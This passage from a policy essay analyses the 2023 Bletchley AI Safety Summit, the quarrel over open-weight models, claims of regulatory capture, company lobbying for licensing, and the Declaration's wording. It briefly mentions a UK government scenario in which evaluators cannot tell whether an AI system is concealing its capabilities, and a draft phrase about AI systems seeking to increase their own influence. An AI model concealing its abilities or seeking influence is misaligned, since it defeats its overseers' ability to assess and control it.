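Nick Clegg, who represented Meta at the summit with LeCun, had been playing down the dangers of AI since the summer. The day after Meta released Llama 2 in July, he told the BBC that the hype had "somewhat run ahead of the technology", that warnings of catastrophe concerned models that did not yet exist, and that the models Meta was releasing were "in many ways" quite stupid. Dame Wendy Hall, who co-chaired the government's AI review, had compared open release to handing people a template for a nuclear bomb, and Clegg called this "complete hyperbole", according to LBC's *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023).

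This was a reasonable defence of Llama 2, but it depends on the model's limited capabilities, so it becomes weaker as models improve. Someone who fully accepted it could still oppose the open release of a much more capable successor.

At an event in London just before the summit, Clegg compared the alarm about AI to past "moral panics" over radio, the bicycle, video games and the internet. He complained that critics were trying to outdo one another with outlandish theories. He also recalled predictions from ten years earlier that automation would by then have put every truck driver out of work, though the United States had a shortage of drivers.

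Clegg's comparison with bicycles proves little, because he picked alarms that turned out to be false. Anyone could answer with warnings that turned out to be true, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. The forecast about truck drivers is a better example, because it was a specific prediction about automation and it failed. That failure is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is little evidence of what a model could do once somebody has built it.

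On the morning the summit opened, Clegg returned to the BBC with a more constructive message. According to The New Daily's *Meta warns AI could interfere with 2024 UK elections* (2023), he called the summit a "worthwhile endeavour" but worried that speculative predictions would crowd out nearer problems. He wanted governments and industry to work together "right now" on the use of AI-generated material in the following year's elections. He also preferred regulating particular uses of AI to managing the technology by statute. His policy position was close to LeCun's and Ng's, but he did not repeat their accusations.

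The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the BBC that Meta's Nick Clegg was "absolutely right" and that the summit would discuss such harms that day. The government's published programme already covered the effects of AI on society, so Dowden's remark is evidence that he agreed with Clegg, not that Clegg had changed the agenda.

Focusing on nearer-term harms does not automatically strengthen the case for open models. Stopping election interference depends partly on monitoring how a model is used, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. Critics of Meta's approach were already citing disinformation as a reason for caution.

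Opinions about catastrophe did not always match business models. Cohere kept its language models closed at the time, but its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, also thought that talk of existential risk distracted public policy from misinformation and other immediate threats. Musk took existential risk seriously and criticised OpenAI for being closed.

### The joint statement on openness

The most widely supported pro-openness text was Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published on 31 October, the day before the summit. LeCun signed it, and press coverage tended to treat it as part of his campaign, but its argument was milder than his.

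| | LeCun's interview and posts | The joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | "Preposterous" | No view on how likely it is; wants protection from "society-scale harm" |
| Danger of open models | Little on misuse | Open models carry risks, and so do proprietary ones |
| Effect of regulation | A few companies will inevitably control AI | The wrong kind, adopted in haste, can concentrate power |
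| Who is to blame | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Names no person or company |
| Rules it would accept | On products, not on research and development | Wants regulators to have tools to monitor large AI systems |

The signatories concede that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. But they argue that proprietary technology has the same weaknesses and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They call the idea that tight proprietary control is the only path to safety "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They say openness would help independent researchers study the harms, help regulators hold developers to account, and make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

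The argument depends on the word "only". Few opponents believed that keeping every model closed was the only way to be safe, so a reader can reject that idea and still think the most capable models should stay closed. The appeal to scrutiny is sounder, though finding a flaw in published weights does not fix the copies people already have.

The statement does not mention licensing, lobbying, regulatory capture or extinction. The signatories warn against the wrong kind of regulation without saying what that would be. A more specific text would probably have attracted fewer signatures. They acknowledge "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", and say that the meaning of "open" is still under debate. Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative signed alongside Meta's LeCun, only months after the Initiative had rejected the company's description of Llama 2 as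 open source. A signature therefore shows that someone thought openness important for safety, but not that they opposed licensing or would have published the weights of a frontier model.

At least five of the open-side organisations on the summit's guest list had people among the signatories:

- Meta: LeCun and Joelle Pineau
- Mistral: Arthur Mensch, Cédric O and Charles Gorintin
- EleutherAI: Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron
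- Hugging Face: Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite
- Mozilla: Mark Surman, Mitchell Baker and several colleagues

People from these five, counting a Mozilla fellow and the head of Mozilla's investment arm, account for 17 of the first 82 names, or about a fifth. None of the 82 people listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft as an affiliation. Companies and foundations with a direct stake in open models were well represented, but most of the 82 came from elsewhere, including universities, civil liberties groups and journalism. Two were researchers at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

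Two of the people who publicly supported openness by signing had ties to the summit. Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired one of the first day's roundtables, and Jean-Noël Barrot was minister for digital affairs in France, a participating country. Schaake's signature does not show what the others at her roundtable thought, and Barrot's did not commit France to any particular rule, because the statement was broad.

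LeCun and about 70 others had signed the statement when it came out, according to DistilINFO. By 16 December 2025, the page listed 1,821 signatures. The later count does not measure opinion at the time of the summit, and neither count supports LeCun's claim about what most academics thought, because people who sign open letters are not a representative sample. In May 2023, Altman and about 375 others had signed a statement on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, according to SiliconANGLE. For the same reason, comparing the two lists does not show which view was more common.

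### The unions and rights groups

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Rishi Sunak a separate open letter that also accused large companies of dominating the summit. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty and the American union federation AFL-CIO, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023).

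Signatories of an open letter called the summit a closed-door event that focused on the remote risks of frontier systems built by the "very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They pointed to harms already happening, such as workers being fired by algorithm, loan applicants being profiled by postcode, biometric surveillance, and discredited predictive policing. They wanted the people most exposed to these harms to have an equal say. Kate Bell of the TUC said it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shaped the future of AI.

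Like LeCun and Ng, the letter's signatories thought the summit gave too much attention to speculative catastrophe and feared that a handful of companies would gain power at the expense of small businesses. But the unions and rights groups were worried about what companies and public bodies were already doing to people with AI, whereas LeCun and Ng were worried about what governments might stop developers from doing. The groups' demands, as the coordinators set them out, did not concern publishing weights, and their criticism applied to Meta as much as to Google.

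Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, made a similar charge about motive, describing belief in existential risk as a "quasi-religious ideology" that big technology companies were using to promote their products and protect their position. She had no rival language model to sell, so she did not share the self-interest that makes LeCun's testimony less reliable, but she was no better placed than he was to know what the executives privately believed.

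Mozilla, the digital rights group Access Now and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, signed the letter to Sunak. People from all three signed the joint statement on openness a day later. Wanting open models was consistent with objecting to a summit at which Meta had a prominent seat.

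## Evidence that closed companies steered the summit toward licensing

LeCun accused his rivals of lobbying for rules that suited them. For this to be true of Bletchley, the closed companies must have wanted licensing, influenced what the summit discussed, and moved its results toward licensing. OpenAI and Microsoft asked governments for licensing, while Google and Anthropic asked for other things. The companies probably had some influence on the agenda, though the evidence is circumstantial. There is very little sign that the summit moved toward licensing.

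### What the companies asked for in 2023

OpenAI made the best-known request. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, written for a hearing on 16 May 2023, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold of capability. He also wanted testing before release and a way to apply licensing rules worldwide. His wording left open whether to require licensing or only registration, which is weaker because a developer only has to tell the government about its model.

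Apart from the threshold, the written text has no exemption for small or open developers. But at the hearing, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman called for a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences for work above a certain scale, and said the law should not hold back small companies, researchers and open-source models working below it. A week later, he and two colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant threshold without licences or audits.

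OpenAI wanted to exempt less capable models from licensing. This exemption would have helped Meta much less than a start-up, and an open developer would have lost it once its models caught up with the leading ones. Altman's proposal covered release as well as development, so it would have applied to publishing weights.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to keep its models closed, and its leaders acknowledged them. Altman told the Senate that the company offered its most powerful models as services partly to protect its intellectual property. In April, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had cited "near-term and commercial incentives against open source" (O'Brien, 2023, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*). His second reason was that a future system might be too dangerous to publish.

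Others at the hearing besides Altman wanted a regulator. The law firm Pillsbury recorded support for a federal AI agency from senators of both parties, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI, also argued for one. Still, Altman's request earned him goodwill. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quoted the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, calling him "night and day compared to other CEOs", but judged the licensing proposal not ready for use.

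Microsoft went at least as far. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress he supported licensing by an independent government body, as the company reminded the Press Herald that November. In a May policy paper, Microsoft had also proposed licences for operators of the data centres that run the most capable models. Microsoft owned such data centres and had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Of all the companies' proposals, this one best fits the objectors' fears, because a rule that kept powerful models inside licensed data centres would be very hard to reconcile with publishing weights that people can run anywhere.

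In comments to the US Commerce Department in June, Google instead asked for existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors, with advice from a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and opposed a "Department of AI". But Google and Microsoft both told a British parliamentary inquiry that they generally supported open technology but thought openly available powerful models posed security risks that called for more guardrails, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

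When Anthropic wrote about the summit, it wanted binding rules of some kind but did not ask for licences. *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) presented the company's responsible scaling policy, its rules for adding safeguards as models become more capable, as a prototype for regulation and "not as an alternative to regulation". Anthropic asked for more money for NIST and for governments to develop their own ability to test models. It argued that independent testing would help companies with fewer resources compete with large ones. That could be true if the government pays for the tests, but is less likely if each developer has to.

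OpenAI did not ask for licensing in its formal submission to the summit either. OpenAI (2023) described a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks and its practice of sharing its best models' weights only with Microsoft. This is only slight evidence against the charge, because the UK government had asked companies about their own practices, not the laws they wanted.

The closest thing to a shared proposal was an academic paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues published in July 2023. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft wrote it with university and think-tank researchers. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were building, and ways to enforce the standards, which might include licensing. It gave three reasons why such models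 were hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to stop misuse once a model is in use, and the abilities can spread quickly through theft or open release.

The paper is good evidence that people inside these companies took licensing seriously and saw open release as part of the problem. It is weaker evidence of company policy, since Google DeepMind staff put their names to it only weeks after Google had told the US government that it did not want a dedicated AI regulator.

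Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). This fits poorly with the theory that he had wanted licences to keep out rivals, because open models were closer behind OpenAI by then and a barrier would have been more useful to it. It also fits poorly with the view that his 2023 request reflected a settled conviction about safety. The mood in Washington had changed too, and he may have adjusted to it.

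### How "frontier AI" reached the summit's agenda

The UK government's vocabulary changed during 2023, and the new term was one that the closed companies were using.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | The UK announces £100 million for a "Foundation Model Taskforce" to build national capability and encourage the use of safe models |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street |
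| 7 June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| July | Anderljung and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Regulation* |
| 21 July | Seven companies, including Meta, make commitments at the White House about models beyond the "current industry frontier" |
| 26 July | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum |
| September | The taskforce becomes the "Frontier AI Taskforce", and the UK publishes the summit's scope, which defines "frontier AI" |

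The companies created the Forum to support safety research, agree on good practice and share information with governments. They restricted membership to companies that build frontier models. Meta had released Llama 2 a week earlier but was not a founder, and it joined in 2024. According to OpenAI, one of the Forum's working groups was setting up a confidential channel for laboratories to tell one another about dangerous capabilities. That is sensible if the danger is real, but a body of this kind can also help its members agree on what to tell governments.

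The UK's definition resembles the Forum's more than the paper's. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models partly by danger, as models that might be capable enough to severely threaten public safety. The Forum didn't mention danger and defined them as large models that can do a wide variety of tasks and exceed the most advanced existing models. The UK kept the phrase about a wide variety of tasks and changed "exceed" to "match or exceed", so officials had quite possibly read the Forum's announcement.

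Officials could borrow the companies' definition without taking instructions from them, though. They needed a term that separated the models behind ChatGPT from ordinary software, and the companies building those models had one ready. People who distrusted the companies also used it. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which warned about regulatory capture, defined frontier AI in almost the same words as the government. Meta used the term in its submission. The definition also doesn't obviously favour the closed companies, since it covered their own best products first.

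A draft of the scope document that changed after a company asked for the change would be much stronger evidence, as would an email or meeting note recording the request. The committee's chapter on open models and capture cites nothing of this kind.

The companies' access to ministers is more suspicious than their vocabulary. The heads of the three laboratories that LeCun accused met the prime minister two weeks before he announced the summit, and the government recorded that they had discussed existential threats along with disinformation and national security. The same three laboratories later agreed to let the taskforce examine their models. But Sunak had other reasons to be interested, since hundreds of people, many of them academics, signed the statement on extinction risk between that meeting and his announcement. He also announced a summit about AI safety before the Forum existed and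 before Anderljung and colleagues published their paper, so these could have narrowed its agenda but not prompted it.

Ian Hogarth, the investor who ran the taskforce, also attracted scrutiny because he had invested in businesses closely connected with the policy he was going to lead. The government confirmed that he would sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. The Lords committee found "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. But it complained that the public had too little information about how the government was managing the conflict, and asked for a public statement within six months of any such appointment.

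### What research on capture has found

Most people who alleged capture in 2023 meant that large firms wanted strict rules to block competitors. Researchers use the term more broadly. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues call a policy captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Under this definition, a harmful law that companies lobbied for counts as capture whether it is weak or strict, but one that officials devised by themselves does not.

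Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and campaign groups. Three interviews were with people at EU organisations and one was with someone at a British think tank. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

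| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' deference to industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The objectors alleged agenda-setting at Bletchley, so the high count makes their suspicion more plausible. But the interviewer showed experts a list of possible channels and asked which mattered most, so the counts partly measure how easily experts recognised an item. They don't measure how often companies succeeded, and the questions were about the United States.

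The other findings fit the objectors' account less well. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and most did not think that companies had already captured US policy. Some pointed to industry attempts to soften the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold above which stricter duties applied. Closed companies also lobbied against parts of the law. In June 2023, *Time* reported that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken it while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. A company that asks for licences for future models while resisting duties on its current products is acting in its own interest, but that is a different aim from shutting out rivals.

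Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. But the count includes lobbyists for open developers and for companies that only use AI, and it doesn't record what any of them asked for.

News coverage offers some similar evidence. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways companies can capture regulation and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common kinds involved shaping public debate and breaking existing laws or interpreting them contentiously. The researchers say they were not measuring how much capture takes place, and the articles cover only what journalists chose to report.

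Birhane and colleagues also found that one of the most frequent justifications for these practices was that regulation stifles innovation. Ng made that argument in 2023 while attacking the closed companies. Birhane and colleagues include Meta in their definition of "Big AI", along with OpenAI and Anthropic. One of their examples of people moving between government and industry is Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became a Mistral shareholder and adviser, and who signed Mozilla's statement on openness.

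### Whether the summit moved toward licensing

The UK government was already reluctant to legislate before it planned the summit. Its March 2023 policy paper left AI to existing regulators, who were to follow five principles without any new legal duty to do so. In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak said the UK would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the summit, cited a Washington Post description of his approach as light-touch and friendly to business.

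The summit's results fit that approach. One roundtable's remit included licensing, but the Declaration does not mention it. The testing agreement was voluntary, and the new AI Safety Institute had no power to block a model. The technology secretary later told Parliament that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation".

The objectors could reasonably answer that testing before release is the main part of a licensing system. Once a government has the laboratories, the staff and routine early access to new models, it needs only a law allowing it to block a release. Anthropic openly hoped that such arrangements would lead to regulation. But no government took that step at Bletchley, and Meta and Mistral accepted the same testing as their closed rivals.

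The results better fit a different charge of capture, that companies used their influence to avoid binding rules. Every company at the summit left with commitments that were not legally binding, which is close to the outcome that most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared. If industry influence produced this outcome, Meta benefited along with the other companies. But influence may not be needed to explain it, because the government had already chosen light-touch regulation in March.

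### The House of Lords inquiry and the government's answer

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee examined large language models in the months around the summit, heard 41 expert witnesses and reported in February 2024. It concluded that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". Companies might lobby for favourable rules, or officials without technical knowledge might come to rely on a small group of private experts who mostly think alike. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, similarly argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and that in this field those people often work for the dominant companies.

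The committee warned of the danger of capture but did not find that anyone had captured the summit or the government. It described both open and closed developers as competing for rules that suited them.

The committee recommended that the government make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, favour neither side on open models, and avoid stifling providers of low-risk ones. It also wanted a quick review of the security implications. The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, had told the inquiry that he would be "very much in favour" of open models if they could stay as they were, but he was worried about what the next generation might let malicious users do.

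The committee agreed with the objectors on many points. It considered fears of human extinction exaggerated and thought the government had become too preoccupied with a narrow idea of safety. Yet it called reliance on voluntary commitments from a few firms naive and asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models. The peers were worried about regulatory capture, but they wanted stricter rules for powerful models than the government did. They considered these positions compatible because they also wanted safeguards inside government, such as outside criticism of draft policies and checks on how new standards would affect competition.

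In its reply that April, signed by Donelan (2024), the government agreed that open models would help competition and innovation. It promised that any future rules would be targeted and would avoid or minimise harm to valuable open-source work. It said binding requirements might prove necessary for the developers of the most powerful systems, but it would not rush to legislate before it understood the evidence. It also said that researchers joining the AI Safety Institute had to declare conflicts of interest. Computer Weekly reported that the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, responded by criticising the lack of action on competition and on capture in public bodies.

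Donelan (2024) answered her more directly in a second letter, in May. Donelan wrote that promoting competition was already a core aim of the government's plan for digital regulation, and that officials were talking to OpenUK, Mozilla and the code-sharing site GitHub. She added that the government had reduced its dependence on outside advice by hiring its own technical experts. In-house experts make officials better informed, which addresses half of the committee's worry, but many of the institute's experts came from leading AI companies and might well have brought those companies' assumptions with them.

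### Interests on the open side

Companies that backed open models also had money at stake. In December 2023, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group that campaigns for open AI development. O'Brien listed Dell, Sony and the chipmakers AMD and Intel among its members, along with universities and start-ups. Companies that sell computers and chips gain when more customers run models on their own machines. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it gave up little by releasing a model for free, and free models put pressure on its rivals' prices.

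IBM's head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, called the closed companies' warnings "a classic regulatory capture approach". He compared them to Microsoft's long resistance to open-source programs that could compete with Windows and Office. IBM, an early supporter of the open-source system Linux, had been on the other side of that dispute. The investors who objected also had a stake. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to President Biden about his executive order, and Mistral's chief executive was among the signatories. An Andreessen Horowitz partner told the Press Herald that even a requirement to report to the government would make AI more expensive to develop.

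An accusation of regulatory capture can be a lobbying tactic. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses that name for cases where an industry complains of capture to avoid regulation. Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of companies whose accusations served their own interests, and included LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz among their examples.

None of this settles who was right. Padilla could be right about Microsoft's history, and Microsoft could still be right about the security risks of powerful open models. If governments disregarded anyone with a financial interest, they would have to ignore nearly everyone who had built a large model.

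OpenAI's submission to the summit describes a test in which people looked for information relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, first with GPT-4 and then with ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, but the company concluded that access to the model was not enough by itself to let someone obtain a weapon. It also reported that GPT-4 was poor at building working cyberattacks. These findings are modest for a company accused of spreading fear. Other researchers could run the same comparison on a model whose weights Meta had published.

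## What the Declaration says and leaves out

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the one statement that all the participating governments agreed to, gives little sign that either side won the argument over open models. It does not mention open-source or open-weight models, licensing, competition or market concentration. The word "open" appears once, where the governments promise to contribute "in an open manner" to wider international discussions.

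The Declaration is not binding. Its signatories affirm, note, encourage and resolve, and no company signed it. But officials and lobbyists can quote its wording for years, and several of its phrases are relevant to open models without naming them.

### Phrases that both sides could use

The Declaration defines frontier AI by what a model can do, regardless of how it is released. Closed companies could welcome this definition because it covers open models that are capable enough, while open developers could welcome it because it excluded nearly all their 2023 models.

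Whether the Declaration's definition of frontier AI covers open models from companies like Meta depends on what "today's" means in the phrase "today's most advanced models". If it means the best models at any given moment, open models that always trail by a few months never count as frontier AI. But if it means the best models of November 2023, the leading open models passed that mark long ago. The first reading is more natural for a technology that moves this quickly, but it has the odd result that open models could become more dangerous every year without ever meeting the definition.

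The definition also covers some narrow systems "that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", and this clause may affect open developers sooner than the rest of the definition. Biological design tools are programs, such as RFDiffusion, that help scientists design new proteins. In its discussion paper for the summit, the UK government observed that developers often release these tools as open source, which makes safeguards difficult. So in 2023 the definition may have most directly affected researchers who had published a specialised tool, a group that hardly featured in the quarrel between Meta and OpenAI.

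The Declaration's strongest sentence warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. Lewis Liu, founder of Eigen Technologies, thought it reflected an agenda set by large companies. In City AM's *AI*, he called it "doom mongering" that echoed OpenAI and its peers, and said start-ups feared that big technology companies could stifle open-source AI.

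Closed companies had used such language, but so had many academics with no commercial stake, so the wording doesn't reveal whose influence produced it. The sentence places no obligations on developers, but it gives governments a premise for restricting open release, since published weights make deliberate harm harder to prevent. An open developer could answer that the sentence is about what models can do, and that the signatories never said that publishing weights adds to the danger.

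Liu's complaint also overlooks much of the Declaration. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the Declaration covers human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, if only in "broad strokes". The signatories also noted the risks of deceptive content, which is close to what Nick Clegg of Meta had wanted governments to focus on.

The passage on responsibility is less favourable to Meta. The governments affirmed that those developing frontier capabilities have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring the safety of their systems, including through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". This puts a special duty on model developers, which is closer to what OpenAI and Microsoft had sought than to the rules on products that LeCun and Ng preferred.

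An open-weight developer can test and evaluate a model before release as well as anyone else. After release, the developer is supposed to be "ensuring" the model's safety, which is difficult because strangers can retrain it. If a hobbyist turns a harmless released model into a harmful one, the Declaration doesn't settle whether the original developer, the hobbyist or both are responsible.

The Declaration's sentence on developers' responsibility for safety names two measures, safety testing and evaluations, and open developers can take some comfort that they can carry out both. The sentence leaves out monitoring users and withdrawing a faulty model, which the UK government had included in its paper on safety processes a few days earlier, though a strict government could count these as "other appropriate measures".

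The Declaration encourages "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about developers' plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. A closed company can satisfy that by publishing a safety policy, as several had just done, without letting anyone examine its model's weights. Outsiders can examine published weights, and the UK government conceded in Annex A, its paper on future risks, that closed models are "intrinsically less transparent", but Meta could publish every weight it had and still fall short if it had no plan for dealing with misuse.

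The qualifier "context-appropriate" helps both open-weight and closed developers. Meta could argue that monitoring methods designed for an API are not appropriate for a model people download. A closed company could use the same qualifier to justify keeping its training data secret.

The passage on regulation is the most favourable to open developers. In it, the signatories recognised that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach that maximises the benefits of AI and takes the risks into account. A company such as Mistral could quote this against a licensing scheme, or in favour of an exemption for low-risk models. But a government that thought releasing a powerful model was very dangerous could call a licence proportionate. The commitment is also very weak, because the signatories agreed only that countries should consider the importance of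 such an approach.

The same passage allows countries to classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". One country could therefore require licences for frontier models while another exempted open ones, and both policies would be consistent with the Declaration.

The governments also welcomed policies that would help developing countries build their own AI capacity, and they backed an international network of research on frontier safety. Advocates of open models would say that downloadable weights serve both aims, since they let people adapt and study a model without a foreign company's permission. The Declaration does not mention downloadable weights as a way to pursue either aim.

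### What the host had already written about open models

The Declaration does not mention open models, even though the UK government had discussed them fairly even-handedly in both of its preparatory papers. Both papers carry a notice that they are not government policy, which probably made it easier for officials to discuss a contested subject.

In the discussion paper, the UK government set out the dangers of a release that nobody can undo, but also called open release "essential for innovation" and for broader research into both AI safety and beneficial uses. The panel that commented on the paper included Yoshua Bengio, who had warned of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, who had defended open models, though the government did not claim that the paper represented their views.

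Annex A, which the UK government published on 25 October, compares markets with open models to markets with only a few closed ones. The government noted that open models allow outside scrutiny but can be misused and give a regulator far more people to oversee. A market with only a few closed models offers fewer chances for misuse, but a single fault or hidden bias in one model could spread to everything built on it. The government also saw risks in unequal access and market concentration, particularly if large technology firms kept buying AI start-ups.

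The annex also has five scenarios for 2030, which spread the blame around:

- In the first, open-source developers combine existing systems into highly autonomous agents. Attacks on infrastructure become more frequent and severe, and terrorist groups try to use the tools to develop biological weapons. Some of the developers had left large laboratories because they were worried about concentrated power.
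- In the second, large companies tightly control access to AI, most users consider it technically safe, and the damage comes from unemployment and inequality.
- In the third, big laboratories, start-ups and open-source developers compete in a diverse market, and the authorities struggle with the volume of fraud and other misuse.
- In the fourth, a large company launches a system it describes as artificial general intelligence and keeps the weights private. Evaluators cannot tell whether the system is concealing what it can do.
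- In the fifth, progress disappoints, and smaller developers get a chance to catch up.

The government deliberately left out largely benign scenarios and stressed that none of those it included was a prediction. Quoting only the first scenario to argue against open release would therefore be misleading.

A week before the summit, the host, the UK, had already published text recognising that open release brings both risks and benefits. A sentence in the Declaration saying the same would have added nothing to it.

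The Declaration may omit open models simply because the summit focused on the frontier. A diagram in the discussion paper places "sub-frontier foundation models" outside the summit's scope. In Annex A, the government judged that open-source models would "almost certainly improve behind the Frontier" and would pose different regulatory challenges. Anyone who accepted both points could regard open models as mostly a subject for another meeting and draft a statement about the frontier without considering them.

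This explains some of the omission, but probably not all of it. The organisers had put open-source AI on the programme of two roundtables, and the chairs' summaries, which the UK published separately, discuss open models. The government had also named Meta as a company with the resources to compete at the frontier, so it knew that its prediction might be wrong.

### The draft of 16 October

Officials circulated a draft before the summit and hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted passages from a version dated 16 October in their Bloomberg article, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. Most of these passages remain in the final Declaration, with changes.

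| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| How people develop and use AI | "must be" human-centric, safe and responsible | "should be" |
| Source of catastrophic harm | the "most dangerous capabilities" | the "most significant capabilities" |
| Misuse and loss of control | "the most significant of these risks" | "substantial risks" |
| What loss of control means | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
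| Which frontier systems carry special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| Measures of safety | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

Nearly all of these changes make the text milder. The word "dangerous" appears in four of the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted but nowhere in the Declaration. The Declaration also omits the idea of AI systems seeking influence for themselves, the sort of idea LeCun ridiculed. If the closed companies wanted governments to sound as alarmed as possible, the changes in the last two weeks went against them. But the Declaration still includes deliberate misuse, the danger on which open models are most vulnerable to criticism.

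None of the quoted passages concerns open models, licensing or competition, and the reporting does not show anyone adding or removing a clause on these subjects. This is weak evidence that no such clause existed, because Bloomberg published only extracts and the negotiations were unfinished. It is unclear who asked for the milder wording.

Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission was keen for any agreed approach to fit the EU's own AI legislation. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, including how to treat open-source models, so the Commission had a reason to avoid a separate international promise about them. The reference to "applicable legal frameworks" in the final Declaration would have suited the Commission, though this doesn't prove that it asked for the phrase.

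### Governments that did name open models

Two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directly addressed open weights. Section 4.6 required the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, to hold a public consultation on "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful models with both beneficial and dangerous uses, "for which the model weights are widely available". The agency had to ask companies, academics and civil society about the models' risks and benefits and about suitable policies.

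The Federal Register published the official text of the American executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 1 November, the day the countries agreed the Declaration. The American government covered open weights in its own order but signed an international statement that left them out.

One government writing a long order can go into more detail than 28 countries and the EU writing a short statement, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But the American order committed the government to finding out whether open models were good or bad, without requiring anyone to decide first. The Bletchley signatories had agreed to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of frontier risks, and they could have listed open weights as one thing to study without taking a side.

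After the American consultation, the NTIA found too little evidence about the marginal risks of widely available weights to justify restricting them, and advised the government to keep the option open for future models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published its own code of conduct on the same day as Biden's order. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers voluntary guidance to organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", and asks them to follow it in line with the level of risk. It selects its audience by capability, much as the Declaration does, and all seven G7 countries signed both. Governments had thus arrived at a similar focus in a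 separate process, which is some evidence against the charge that closed companies had planted their idea of the frontier at Bletchley, although companies could have lobbied in the G7 process too.

Later international texts have been more explicit about openness. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, which the US, the UK and China all endorsed, says that "open-source AI applications" can, "where appropriate", help AI spread and adapt across sectors. In May 2026, ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed separate labels for different degrees of openness. Llama 2 would count as "weights available", not "open weights" or "open source", because of its restrictions on use. The Open Source Initiative's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) reports that the ministers thanked the organisation for its help.

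The Declaration does not mention open source, so it does not support Computer Weekly's description of New Delhi as a turning point after earlier summits had portrayed open source as a security risk. That portrayal may be true of what people said at Bletchley.

### Three readings of the silence

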